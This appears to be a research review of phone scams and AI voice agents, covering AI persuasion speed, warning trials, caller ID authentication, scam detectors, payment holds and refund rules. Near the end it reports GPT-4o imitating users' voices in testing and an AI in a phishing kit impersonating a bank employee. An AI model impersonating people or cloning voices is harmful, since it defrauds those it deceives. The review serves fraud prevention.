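To estimate roughly how large the change could be, suppose people read 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult, and speakers say 150. That speaking rate, 2.5 words a second, is the top of the normal range that Wood and colleagues gave.

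| | Debater's 54-word reply | AI's 294-word reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 95 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Time to read | About 14 seconds | About 74 seconds |
| Words delivered per minute in text | About 30 | About 240 |
| Time to say aloud | About 22 seconds | About 118 seconds |
| Words delivered per minute in speech | 150 | 150 |

The AI can deliver words about eight times as fast as a human debater in text, but at the same speed in speech. Speaking slows the AI by a little over a third and makes the human five times as fast, so most of the AI's lost advantage would come from the human no longer having to type. The two or three seconds current voice agents take to reply would make little difference to this calculation.

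This matters most if people are choosing between an AI and a human persuader. It is less useful for judging whether a voice agent is more worrying than a chatbot, because the AI loses only some of its speed when it talks.

Whole conversations suggest that the loss in speed could be larger than a third. In Hackenburg and colleagues' text experiments, six replies of 294 words over 14 minutes would come to about 126 words a minute from the AI alone, though the 14-minute figure also covers conversations with humans. Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations averaged 1,310 words in 10.4 minutes, also about 126 words a minute, but that count seems to include both speakers. If the AI did half the talking, it delivered words at half the speed of the text AI. Some of that difference probably comes from the researchers' limit on the length of its spoken replies.

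The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many people skim long messages and may not take in all 294 words, so the loss from switching to speech could be smaller. A voice agent could also fit more claims into each minute by speaking concisely. The slowed-down AI made a claim about every 29 words, while the ordinary one made a claim about every 52. But the loss could be larger if the argument is difficult, because such arguments may persuade less when people can only hear them, as in Chaiken's experiment.

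Human speakers' voices might also make them more persuasive in ways that a word count doesn't measure. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that rapport may matter more in spoken or face-to-face conversation, but they cite studies suggesting the benefit is modest. One found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. Another found that listening attentively and without judgement didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

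### Combining information with pressure

The AI in these experiments persuaded people by giving them dozens of claims, without having to frighten or rush them. They could end the conversation after the second exchange. A scam caller usually relies on pressure and emotion instead, and needs the target to accept only a few claims.

Information can still reduce deliberation if there is too much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to question its claims. But it isn't clear that the AI worked by overwhelming people, because opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's influence didn't fade faster than the humans'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

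A political campaign also needs people to keep their new opinion until they vote, whereas a scammer needs the target to believe the story only until the money has gone. Even an effect that disappears within an hour could be enough for a scam.

A voice agent could use both methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* describes a version of GPT-Live that works over the phone and lets developers set its tone, pace and conversational style. If a stronger text model supplied the content, the agent could answer each of a customer's doubts with a detailed argument in a gentle or stern voice. It could also keep calling. The lender's AI made almost two calls a day to borrowers who still hadn't paid, for up to a year, long after the human callers had reduced their efforts.

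Evidence from debt collection suggests that people may feel less obliged to keep a promise made to a voice agent than one made to a person. A more human voice might remove that difference, especially if the listener doesn't know that a machine is speaking. No experiment has yet combined a current language model, a convincing voice and real pressure to hand over money. Voice agents could also give people more time to decide. OpenAI says GPT-Live can stay quiet while someone thinks, and a developer could tell it to suggest calling back the next day.

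*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in experiments hasn't appeared in the real world. The sales calls are a partial exception, since customers bought a real product, but the chatbot only matched good human workers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that political campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages and sometimes using them to persuade voters, but this isn't evidence that the messages work.

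One obstacle is getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part, and their conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Few people would give an unexpected caller that long. A caller who has only a minute can't make 37 claims, so they have more reason to use urgency.

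## Warnings, training and disclosure

One way to protect people from manipulative calls is to prepare them, for example by telling them which scams are going around, how fraudsters persuade, or how human an AI voice can sound. This information helps only if people can use it during the call, while someone is waiting for an answer. Several researchers have tested this by warning or training people and then phoning them with a mock scam. These trials can show whether preparation helps on a live call from a human. They can't show whether calls are harder to prepare for than emails, because no group received the same scam in writing.

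### Phoning past victims before the scammers do

Fraudsters trade lists of past victims because some of them will pay again. When the FBI seized such lists, volunteers working with AARP began phoning the people on them to explain the scams and help them plan a response. Pratkanis described experiments on these calls in testimony in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Old Scams-New Victims* (2006). A few days after each warning, professional telemarketers tried a simulated scam on the same people. The warnings cut the share who fell for it by about half.

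According to Pratkanis, the best messages combined a specific warning with a way of coping, especially a plan for getting off the phone. Messages that mainly frightened people didn't work, and in one study they slightly increased the number of victims. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024) describes an attempt in which people were asked to imagine, whenever a telemarketer called, that a person in a black ski mask was at their door asking for money. This did not stop them from responding to a later mock scam.

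Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested how long a warning remains effective and whether it protects people against a different scam. Volunteers phoned past victims of telemarketing fraud and warned them about one of two types of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned them and a group who had received no warning. The assistant said that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. The assistant asked them to accept a package containing information and an invoice, but not to pay during the call.

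Both warnings reduced the number of people who accepted without reservation, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. A warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but it mostly led people to accept the package with some scepticism.

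Those sceptical people had still agreed to the next step, so a real fraudster would have had another chance to persuade them. But asking for something in writing can be a sensible way to check an offer, because a relative can read it too. The study's measure can't distinguish people who wanted to check from people who were giving in reluctantly.

The more relevant warning faded first, which is also odd. The FTC's review cites this study as limited evidence that people remember the gist of a warning longer than the details. But people who heard about the same scam should have remembered the gist too, so chance may partly explain the result.

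### A leaflet that seemed to work for a week

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) tested written training on researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Some research groups received an emailed leaflet on how phone scammers operate, how to detect them and what to do. They also got a staff card holder with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

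One or two weeks later, students phoned 48 employees and told them their computers were sending out spam. The callers said they had fixed the same problem for three other people that morning and that it would take two or three minutes. They asked each employee to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website.

| Training the employee remembered | People called | Installed the software |
|---|---|---|
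| None | 26 | 12 (46.15%) |
| One week earlier | 11 | 1 (9.09%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 (54.55%) |

Bullée and colleagues conclude that such campaigns work only in the short term. This is plausible, but the apparent loss of protection in the second week depends on five people. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a probability of about 6% that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the one-week and two-week groups. The probability is about the same for the difference between the one-week group and those who remembered no training.

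The researchers counted anyone who couldn't remember the leaflet or card holder as untrained, even if that person had received both. Two-thirds of the potential participants were supposed to get the training, but only 22 of the 48 people called remembered it. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, which would make the training look more effective at one week. That difference can't easily explain the poor result at two weeks, because those employees remembered the leaflet too.

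Bullée later gave somewhat different figures, 17% compliance with training and 40% without, in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The 40% matches the rate for all 48 employees in the original paper, so he may have grouped people differently. The article also describes a survey in which no Dutch academic said they would install software for a cold caller. People this confident have little reason to pay attention to training. Since many employees did comply when called, the survey also suggests that experiments asking people to imagine a scam call can underestimate how many would comply.

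### Teaching students to recognise authority

Most scam training uses examples, but criminals can change the story. In *Training Users to Recognize Persuasion Techniques in Vishing Calls*, Hashmi, George and colleagues (2023) tried to teach the underlying tactics instead. They trained 100 students at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan in online sessions, where everyone heard a recording of a scam call. One group then used a WhatsApp chatbot that played pairs of recordings and asked what they had in common. The exercises covered four ways a caller can use authority: claiming a position, causing fear, taking decisions away from the listener, and insisting that the matter is urgent. The other group had a lecture on the frequency and general warning signs of scam calls.

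Eight days later, a caller claiming to work for the university told the students that it had lost their fee records and that they had to confirm their father's name immediately or risk losing their course enrolments. Half of the students picked up. Of those, 10 of 21 in the tactics group (48%) and 16 of 29 in the general group (55%) gave the name.

Chance could easily explain this difference. Hashmi and colleagues calculated that they needed 356 people to detect a modest benefit, about seven times the number who answered. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether either kind of training helped. A father's name is not very sensitive information, and the call came from a landline number resembling the university's. But the result shows that people can complete a session on phone scams and fall for one the following week.

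The researchers interviewed nine students who had complied and nine who had recognised the scam. Some of the second group remembered the training recording, in which the caller had also talked about lost data. Others found it strange that the university would phone instead of emailing. A few offered to come to the office in person and recognised the scam when the caller objected. This was a useful test, because a real administrator would have had no reason to object. One student said, "When they refused to let me come to the office, I confirmed it."

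### Remembering a warning during the call

The Twente employees who complied after two weeks could still remember the leaflet, so they may have failed to think of it at the right moment. Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, tested whether distraction can cause this. In a questionnaire about psychology, they hid an invented warning that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that con artists exploit this. The 162 participants then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Half read it carefully, while the others solved arithmetic problems as they read.

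The table shows how manipulative people found the advertiser and how willing they were to buy the water, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Judged manipulative: warned | Judged manipulative: not warned | Willing to buy: warned | Willing to buy: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 5.01 | 4.20 | 2.33 | 3.26 |
| Reading with arithmetic | 4.47 | 4.35 | 2.78 | 2.67 |

The warning made careful readers more suspicious and less interested in buying, but it had no detectable effect on readers distracted by arithmetic. Almost everyone who had read the warning could recognise it on a list afterwards, but the distracted readers thought about it less while looking at the advertisement. A person on the phone who is planning a reply while the caller talks may have the same difficulty. However, this experiment used neither speech nor a live exchange, and a fake effect involving bottled water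 is very different from a threat of arrest.

Daiku and colleagues also cite a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims already knew about the method used on them, and 67.4% had not considered during the encounter that it might be a scam. The first figure is compatible with knowledge being linked to a lower risk, as it would be if 90% of the public knew about these methods. The second figure is more informative because it suggests that many victims never thought to apply what they knew.

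A live caller can also argue against a warning. *Mental States*, a study of scam victims, reports that about half of those interviewed had seen a warning from the payment platform while they were paying, and that 12% had asked the scammer about it. The FTC's review describes an experiment by Junger and colleagues in which a friendly researcher approached people in a shopping area with a questionnaire. Every page began with a warning never to share personal or bank details, but this did not significantly reduce the number who gave their bank account number. The experiment was done in person and on paper, so a pleasant human presence may be enough to weaken a warning even without a phone.

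### Making the protection last

Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud*, tested short online lessons in text and video. According to the FTC's review, the benefits lasted at least three months only if people got a reminder. After six months, people who had taken the lessons were no better than anyone else at telling real investment offers from fraudulent ones.

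| Preparation | Tested with | How long it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Phone warning about the same scam | Mock scam call | Two weeks, but not four |
| Phone warning about a different scam | Mock scam call | Still some effect at four weeks |
| Leaflet and card holder | Mock scam call | One week, but not two |
| Online lessons with a reminder | Written investment offers | At least three months, but not six |

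These periods aren't directly comparable, because recognising a fraudulent offer on a screen is easier than refusing a person, and the people who took the online lessons knew they were judging offers. Harris and colleagues' trial can't provide the missing comparison, since it had no unwarned group.

The largest trial of warnings with a real-world outcome tested warnings sent by mail. In *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail fraud, and randomly assigned 2,253 past victims to receive warnings or nothing. Over the next four months, the warnings reduced the share who responded to another mail scam by five percentage points (p = 0.029).

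*A fraud awareness mail campaign* describes what appears to be the same trial. Some people received one letter telling them that they had paid a scammer and might be targeted again. Others also got five more mailings, two weeks apart. Inspectors measured the result by looking for participants' return addresses on mail intercepted on its way to scammers. This is much better evidence than survey answers because it records people's actual attempts to respond. But someone answering a letter can compare it with the warning side by side, which is harder during a call.

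Practice may also work better than description. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* reports that people who had seen a weakened version of an imposter scam were better at recognising a real one. The Lahore students similarly suggested adding a timer to the exercises and examples of scammers who persist after the victim questions them. These additions would prepare people for the scammer's pressure as well as the story.

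### Warnings about AI voices

Scottish listeners tend to assume that a voice with a local accent is human. An earlier experiment, *Eh aye categorisation bias for natural human vs AI augmented voices*, found this tendency in a mostly Scottish group, mainly when they heard the Dundee dialect. People may not expect speech technology to handle a dialect they rarely hear from machines.

Neil Kirk of Abertay University then tested whether a short message could change this assumption. In *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), he reports two experiments with 150 people each. A message explaining that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects made listeners less likely to answer "human", but one that only warned about the risk of AI deception had no measurable effect.

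The message made listeners more cautious but no better at telling AI from human voices, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. The university describes the benefit as fewer AI voices mistaken for real people, but if listeners are no better at telling the two apart, they can only recognize more AI voices by also doubting more human ones.

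An example shows how much a warning could increase doubt about human voices. Suppose a listener's d′ is 0.92, as in the 2026 online game with fake voices, and a warning raises the share of AI voices they catch from 50% to 70%. Under the usual assumptions behind d′, the share of human voices they doubt would rise from about 18% to 35%. Suppose also that 10 of every 1,000 calls come from an AI.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
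|---|---|---|
| AI callers doubted, out of 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Human callers doubted, out of 990 | 177 | 343 |

The listener would catch two more AI callers and doubt roughly 166 more human callers. These numbers are illustrative, and real listeners can also consider the caller's story and phone number. But the imbalance will arise whenever genuine callers greatly outnumber fake ones and listeners can't reliably tell them apart.

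The harm from doubting a genuine call depends on what the listener does next. If a daughter calls to say she is in hospital, a listener who doubts her loses a few minutes by phoning the hospital, but does far more harm by hanging up and ignoring her. Sherman and colleagues measured a milder form of this harm using mock call screens, where one spam warning led people to reject about a third of calls from contacts they knew. A warning about Scottish accents could also make life harder for real people who have them.

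Kirk's listeners classified recordings, so the experiments don't show whether the message would stop anyone from giving money or information to a caller. In Figueiredo and colleagues' trial, many volunteers gave an AI the secret even though, by their own account, they had suspected early on that the callers were machines. A warning that only prompts people to ask whether a voice is human may therefore distract them from asking whether the request is legitimate.

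### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

Disclosure means listeners don't have to judge by ear whether a voice is AI. It also gives them a reason to discount the speaker's friendliness, and may make it easier to hang up. Even when the sales pitch is honest, people have an interest in knowing whether a person or an AI is trying to influence them.

Disclosure can greatly affect what people do. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, it led to far fewer loan renewals, but that doesn't show that people thought more carefully.

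People also disapprove of AI persuasion when they know about it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to consider a campaign contacting them about a political issue that mattered to them. They randomly varied whether the campaigner was a human or an AI chatbot, and whether the purpose was to inform or persuade.

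In both countries, people considered AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns and thought worse of the organisation responsible. Their willingness to take part in the conversation did not fall as consistently, so people might object to an AI campaigner and still talk to it.

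Participants in this experiment didn't have a conversation or hear an argument, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure makes an AI less persuasive. It does show that disclosure can hurt a campaign, which gives campaigns a reason not to disclose unless the law requires it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are moving towards requiring disclosure in politics.

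Telling people the purpose of a call may matter as much as telling them who is speaking. People in the same experiment also disliked outreach that openly aimed to persuade, even when it came from a human. Older studies that the researchers cite found that telling people a message is meant to persuade them makes it less persuasive. An agent that introduces itself as "your bank's AI assistant" discloses that it is a machine, but the customer may still think the call is meant to help when its purpose is to sell a loan.

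Labels also have limits when only some fakes carry them. In *Deepfakes*, a student dissertation from the London School of Economics, 163 people judged whether 16 videos were real. Half the videos were fake, and one group saw warnings on half of those fakes. The warnings did not make people less susceptible overall. The experiment was small and used video, but phone calls would also mix labelled and unlabelled AI. People who get used to honest companies announcing their AI callers may assume that a caller who makes no such announcement is human.

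Someone already committing fraud is unlikely to obey a rule requiring them to disclose that a caller is an AI, especially if obeying it would lose them most of their victims. The AI in the Balonx phishing kit, for example, posed as a bank employee. A disclosure rule therefore protects people mainly from identifiable organisations with something to lose in court, such as lenders, debt collectors and campaigns. That is still useful because these organisations can make millions of lawful calls, but a disclosure rule should not be counted as protection against scams.

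### Which advice to give

To follow the advice in these trials, people have to recognise a tactic or judge a voice during a call, and both are difficult. A fixed rule is easier to follow. Whenever an unexpected caller asks for money, information or access, the listener hangs up and phones the organisation or relative on a number they already have, such as the one on the back of a bank card.

| Advice | Tested with mock scam calls? | Result |
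|---|---|---|
| Recognise scams and their tactics | Yes | Fewer people complied at first, but the benefit often faded within weeks |
| Spot an AI voice | No, only with recordings | More suspicion, with no improvement in telling voices apart |
| Hang up and call a known number | Only in part | A plan for ending the call helped, but nobody tested the call back separately |

AARP's experiments provide partial evidence for the rule. According to the FTC's review, people who had made their own plan for getting off the phone were less responsive to a later mock scam. The review also describes a field test by Kieffer and Mottola in which people who learned about scammers' tactics and the value of waiting and checking became much less likely to respond to a fraudulent offer. The test couldn't show whether the advice to wait contributed. In 2024, the review still listed as an open question whether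 advice to hang up on telemarketers prevents scams.

Even without a direct trial, the rule has three advantages. It doesn't depend on how convincing the voice is, so it should keep working as AI voices improve. It also causes little inconvenience to a genuine caller, such as a bank, which can answer when the customer phones back. People can follow it without deciding whether they believe the caller, which matters if the call has left them too frightened or busy to think clearly.

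A rule to hang up or call back to check has to specify where the number comes from. In Lahore, 18 of the 26 students who gave their father's name also hung up and called a number the caller had supplied, which connected them to the same people. The reporter in Portugal hung up and then trusted the call that came back.

People must also remember the rule, and Daiku and colleagues' results suggest that this is hardest when they are distracted. A single instruction should be easier to recall than a list of tactics, but the Twente employees had one on their card holders, "Verify all requests", and 6 of the 11 who had received it two weeks earlier still installed the software. Researchers could test whether it helps to name physical actions instead, as in "Put the phone down and turn over your bank card".

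Finally, the rule works only against impersonation. Someone who looks up the number of a fraudulent coin dealer or investment company and phones it will reach the fraudster, who will confirm the claims. Phoning a lawful company whose voice agent is pushing an unsuitable loan doesn't help either, because the company will confirm the offer. In those cases, the customer needs to call someone who has nothing to gain from the sale.

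## Safeguards in the phone network, the bank and the voice agent

Advice to hang up and call back protects only people who remember it during the call. Phone companies, banks and the developers of voice agents can help people who forget it or who believe everything they hear. For example, a phone company can check the number on the display, and a bank can hold a payment until the call is over. But these measures also interfere with honest calls and payments, which vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

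### Checking the number

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make caller ID harder to fake. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and that the customer may use the displayed number. A B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and a C means only that it passed the call on from somewhere else. The company at the other end checks the signature before the phone rings. According to the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), this information also helps investigators trace calls and helps software identify which ones to block or label.

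In the field experiments, a familiar name or number had a clearer effect on whether people answered than on what they did next. Authentication should therefore keep some people from picking up, but it offers little protection to those who do. No trial seems to show how much money it saves.

Many calls also arrive without a signature, partly because older phone equipment can't carry one. GSMA (2024), citing a company that sells call authentication, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2023, but only 17% of calls from those carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature.

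A valid signature doesn't prove that a call is legitimate either. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) tracks automated calls that carry valid signatures, and GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* describes falling confidence in calls with A-level attestation. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls from a spoofed number in a cloned version of President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had given them A-level attestation and later paid the FCC $1 million.

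In May 2026, the FCC (2026) proposed making phone companies check more carefully on the companies that send them calls. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) also sets out plans for stricter grading standards. These changes would make false A grades less common, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who rents a number legally. Even a perfect system could have passed all of Tu and colleagues' mock scams, because they came from the researchers' own numbers.

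Authentication can also hurt honest callers whose phone company doesn't sign calls, if software treats a missing signature as suspicious. Sherman and colleagues found that a spam warning can discourage people from answering even callers they know. Authentication also checks only incoming calls. A malicious app on the victim's phone can redirect an outgoing call to the scammer, so even following the advice to phone the bank on its real number would not protect the victim.

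With call screening, an automated voice asks who is calling and why, and the person being called reads the answer before deciding whether to pick up. This makes the start of the call more like a text message, since nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. The listening experiments and the research on turn-taking suggest that this should help people think, but that is an inference. Some honest callers will hang up on the automated voice, and a scammer or a voice agent can easily give it a plausible name and reason.

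### Detecting a scam during the call

A phone could also listen to the conversation and warn its owner. Most detectors transcribe the speech and look for signs of a scam in the words. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works directly from the sound. It cuts the audio into two-second pieces and scores five of them together, so the first score arrives after ten seconds. Every two seconds after that, it scores the latest ten seconds and combines the result with the earlier scores.

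The researchers trained the detector on 1,280 synthetic English calls and tested it on 320 others, half of them scams. Its ROC-AUC was 0.995, which means it would score a random scam call higher than a random honest one 99.5% of the time. This isn't an error rate, which would depend on the cut-off score above which the detector raises the alarm. A lower cut-off catches more scams but interrupts more honest calls.

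The result also doesn't show how early the detector would catch a scam. Vo and colleagues tested it on complete recordings, giving the model at most 94 seconds of each, and the training didn't reward early detection. They had no record of when the signs of fraud appeared in each call, so they couldn't measure the delay before detection. The detector kept up with the audio on a server, but they didn't run it on a phone.

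Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that even a detector with 99.5% accuracy would miss 1,500 of 300,000 attacks. It would also raise many false alarms, because most calls are honest. If it judged 99.5% of honest calls correctly and one call in 1,000 was a scam, it would catch nearly all of the 100 scams in 100,000 calls but wrongly flag about 500 honest calls. About five out of six warnings would be false, and people might learn to ignore them.

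Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest warning people only if they seem to be falling for the scam. This would interrupt people less often, but the software would have to analyse the victim's voice as well as the caller's. A detector that runs entirely on the phone could at least avoid sending a recording of both people to a company.

*Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of voice phishing conversations with four tasks and tests other models on it. Some large models did consistently well on several tasks, but models of every size were poor at identifying the topic and structure of the conversation. A detector with that weakness might recognise suspicious words without knowing whether the caller is still introducing himself or about to ask for money.

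Smaller models that could run on a phone have had some success. *Towards Reliable and Practical Phishing Detection* (2025) tested them in Korean, including on types of attack they hadn't seen in training. It reports that they handled voice phishing reasonably well but struggled with scam texts, possibly because a call gives the software many more words to analyze. If so, the long calls that scammers use to wear people down are also easier to detect.

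Lee and colleagues used their synthetic Chinese calls to test whether models could predict when a scammer was about to ask for personal information or money. Every call was a scam, so the test didn't measure whether models could tell scams from honest calls. When predicting a demand for money in the next turn, the best model that had to work everything out for itself had an average precision of 0.60, compared with 0.02 for guessing. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs.

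One language model did even better, at 0.67, when the researchers told it which tactic the scammer used in each turn. When it relied on another program's guesses about the tactics, its score fell to 0.30, below the 0.51 it got from the words alone. A detector may therefore score much higher in a test that supplies the correct tactics than on a real call. About 36% of the calls that reached a demand for money did so without any request for personal details, so a bank or phone shouldn't wait for such a request.

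Real recordings would be a harder test. The Korean government has released hundreds of transcripts and recordings of scam calls (Sim and Kim, 2025, *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*). Researchers would also need genuine calls from bank fraud teams, because these use much the same words as scams and are probably the calls a detector would most often flag by mistake.

A correct warning may still fail if the caller can explain it away. The phone could send the bank an alert about a suspicious call, and the bank could then hold the next large payment. This would protect someone who ignored the warning, but a false alarm would block a legitimate payment. No trial seems to have tested this combination.

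### Holding the payment

A payment delay gives people time without their having to ask the caller for it. They may calm down, tell a relative or look up the organisation, and bank staff can investigate even if the customer suspects nothing. Participants' excitement in Kircanski and colleagues' experiment soon faded. A scammer can renew a victim's fear, but a delay of a day or more makes this harder.

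Since October 30, 2024, UK payment firms have had up to 72 hours to investigate payments they suspect are fraudulent, according to EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 Gives Banks More Time* (2024). The financial regulator, the FCA (2024), notes that the law doesn't require them to delay any payments. The consultancy Frontier Economics has evaluated other British rules on scams, but its study left out payment delays. There is still no good estimate of how many scams the delays stop.

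Delaying every payment would inconvenience people paying a deposit on a flat or sending money to a stranded relative. In a survey reported by National Australia Bank (NAB, 2023), 40% of Australians said they were "extremely willing" to accept slower payments for better protection, but they may be less patient when their own payment is late. Delaying only suspicious payments avoids most of this inconvenience, but the bank then has to recognise them. A scammer can also call again during the wait, or have the victim send several smaller amounts.

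A banking app can detect that a call is in progress on the phone, so a bank could hold the first payment to a new account until the customer has hung up. This follows directly from the research on live pressure, but no outcome data seem to be available. According to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments*, banks can't see a criminal's contact with a customer until the customer tries to pay. The hold would sometimes delay legitimate payments, such as when a customer pays a plumber while talking to him on the phone. Scammers could get around it by having the victim use another device, or by hanging up and calling back five minutes later, though even a five-minute break might help.

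### Warnings and a way out

Banks also show warnings just before a customer pays. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested these warnings in a simulated banking app. Participants decided whether to pay a kitchen bill, a Facebook Marketplace seller for a laptop, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three payments was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned money for completing the genuine payments and avoiding the fake one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the app, and 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

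People who saw text warnings about the money they could lose, or about what others do, were 18% less likely to fall for the fraud than people whose app showed ordinary warnings. A version of the app that showed warnings only for risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank reduced fraud by 81%. When the fraudulent payment came third, the text warnings no longer had a significant effect, but the version with buttons reduced fraud by 94%.

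The buttons may have worked so well because people could press one, such as "save for later," without first deciding that the payment was a scam or accusing anyone. But the 81% is probably too optimistic for a real bank. For some participants in the risk-based groups, the software that decided when to warn them never made a mistake. The researchers also left out scams that rely entirely on phone calls, so nobody was telling participants to ignore the buttons.

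NAB's figures come from real payments but have no comparison group. In 2023, customers abandoned 12% of payments after a real-time prompt in its app. NAB later reported that between October 2024 and March 2025, customers abandoned payments worth more than A$195 million after an alert. Some of these were presumably scams. However, iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that the prompts also help customers catch their own mistakes. Some people may also have abandoned a genuine payment or made it another way, so the A$195 million is not an estimate of the fraud prevented.

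A live caller can persuade a victim to ignore a bank's payment warning. Customers of the same bank see similar screens, so the caller can describe the warning before it appears, say that it is routine and tell the victim which reason for the payment to choose. When the warning appears as predicted, the victim may find the caller more believable. A caller posing as the bank's fraud team can also claim that a bank employee is behind the theft, so that the victim lies to the staff who phone to check.

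Some banks have specialist teams that talk to customers about high-risk payments. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell". An employee can respond to what the scammer has told the victim, which an on-screen warning cannot do. These conversations probably protect customers better than a warning alone, but they are expensive, and there are no figures for their effect separate from that of other controls.

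Banks can also use warnings as a reason to blame the victim. Which?, a British consumer organisation, heard from people whose banks had refused to refund them because they had ignored a warning. One woman had lost almost £33,000 after phoning a number in a text that seemed to come from her bank. If the scammer has coached someone to dismiss the warning, ignoring it is poor evidence of carelessness.

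### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so both have a reason to interrupt a hurried payment, and the receiving firm has a new reason to keep criminals from opening accounts. One firm told evaluators that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, which included holding riskier payments.

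In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer personally. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, or £73 million less a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, although it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of smaller scams.

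The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there were no similar firms without it for comparison. Frontier Economics' main evidence that the rule worked is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced them by 23% at most. The financial incentive should produce this pattern, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average on their own. In interviews, several firms described new controls they had introduced because of the rule, which strengthens the case that it contributed.

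The PSR, the regulator that introduced the rule, attributes the fall to its policy without qualification, but the evaluation says it can't be definitive about the size of the effect. The effect could also be larger than £73 million, because fraud might have grown without the rule.

Some criminals seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Cavaglieri reports in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* that scammers are also increasingly persuading people to approve card payments. If the entire £39 million increase in international losses came from this shift, the net reduction in losses would be £34 million, less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and administration. This comparison is rough because the two sets of losses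 cover different dates, and it leaves out the distress that people avoid when a scam fails.

There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers careless, as some people had predicted. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to the PSR (2026). But just 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so most could hardly have relied on it. The 3% figure is also a weak measure of how careful people were, because one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care while others rejected none.

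Honest customers also face more checks, mainly on international, cryptocurrency and other high-risk payments, but the evaluation found little evidence of wider harm. The evaluation provides the best evidence that a safeguard has reduced real losses, but it isn't specific to phone scams. Its first-year data also can't yet cover many investment scams, because victims may take 18 months to report them.

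### What developers can control

OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices that the company had created with actors. A separate program monitored the voice as the model spoke and ended the conversation if it didn't match the preset. One reason for these safeguards was that the model had occasionally begun to imitate the user's voice in testing. In internal tests in English, the program caught every meaningful change of voice, and 96% of its flags were correct. It also ended some legitimate conversations, particularly in other languages.

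This is good evidence that a company can stop its own product from cloning voices, but it doesn't show that fraud falls as a result. Criminals can use other products, and many scams don't need a clone. The fake bank employee in the Balonx phishing kit needed only a plausible stranger's voice. Strict limits also affect people who are losing their voice to illness and want to clone it.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, so its refusals mostly carried over to voice. Scam calls are harder to refuse because each sentence may be harmless by itself. Like a scammer, a real bank may tell its voice agent to introduce itself as the bank and ask for the last four digits of an account number. To refuse impersonation reliably, the developer needs to check documents showing that its customer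 has the right to speak for that bank, as well as what the agent says.

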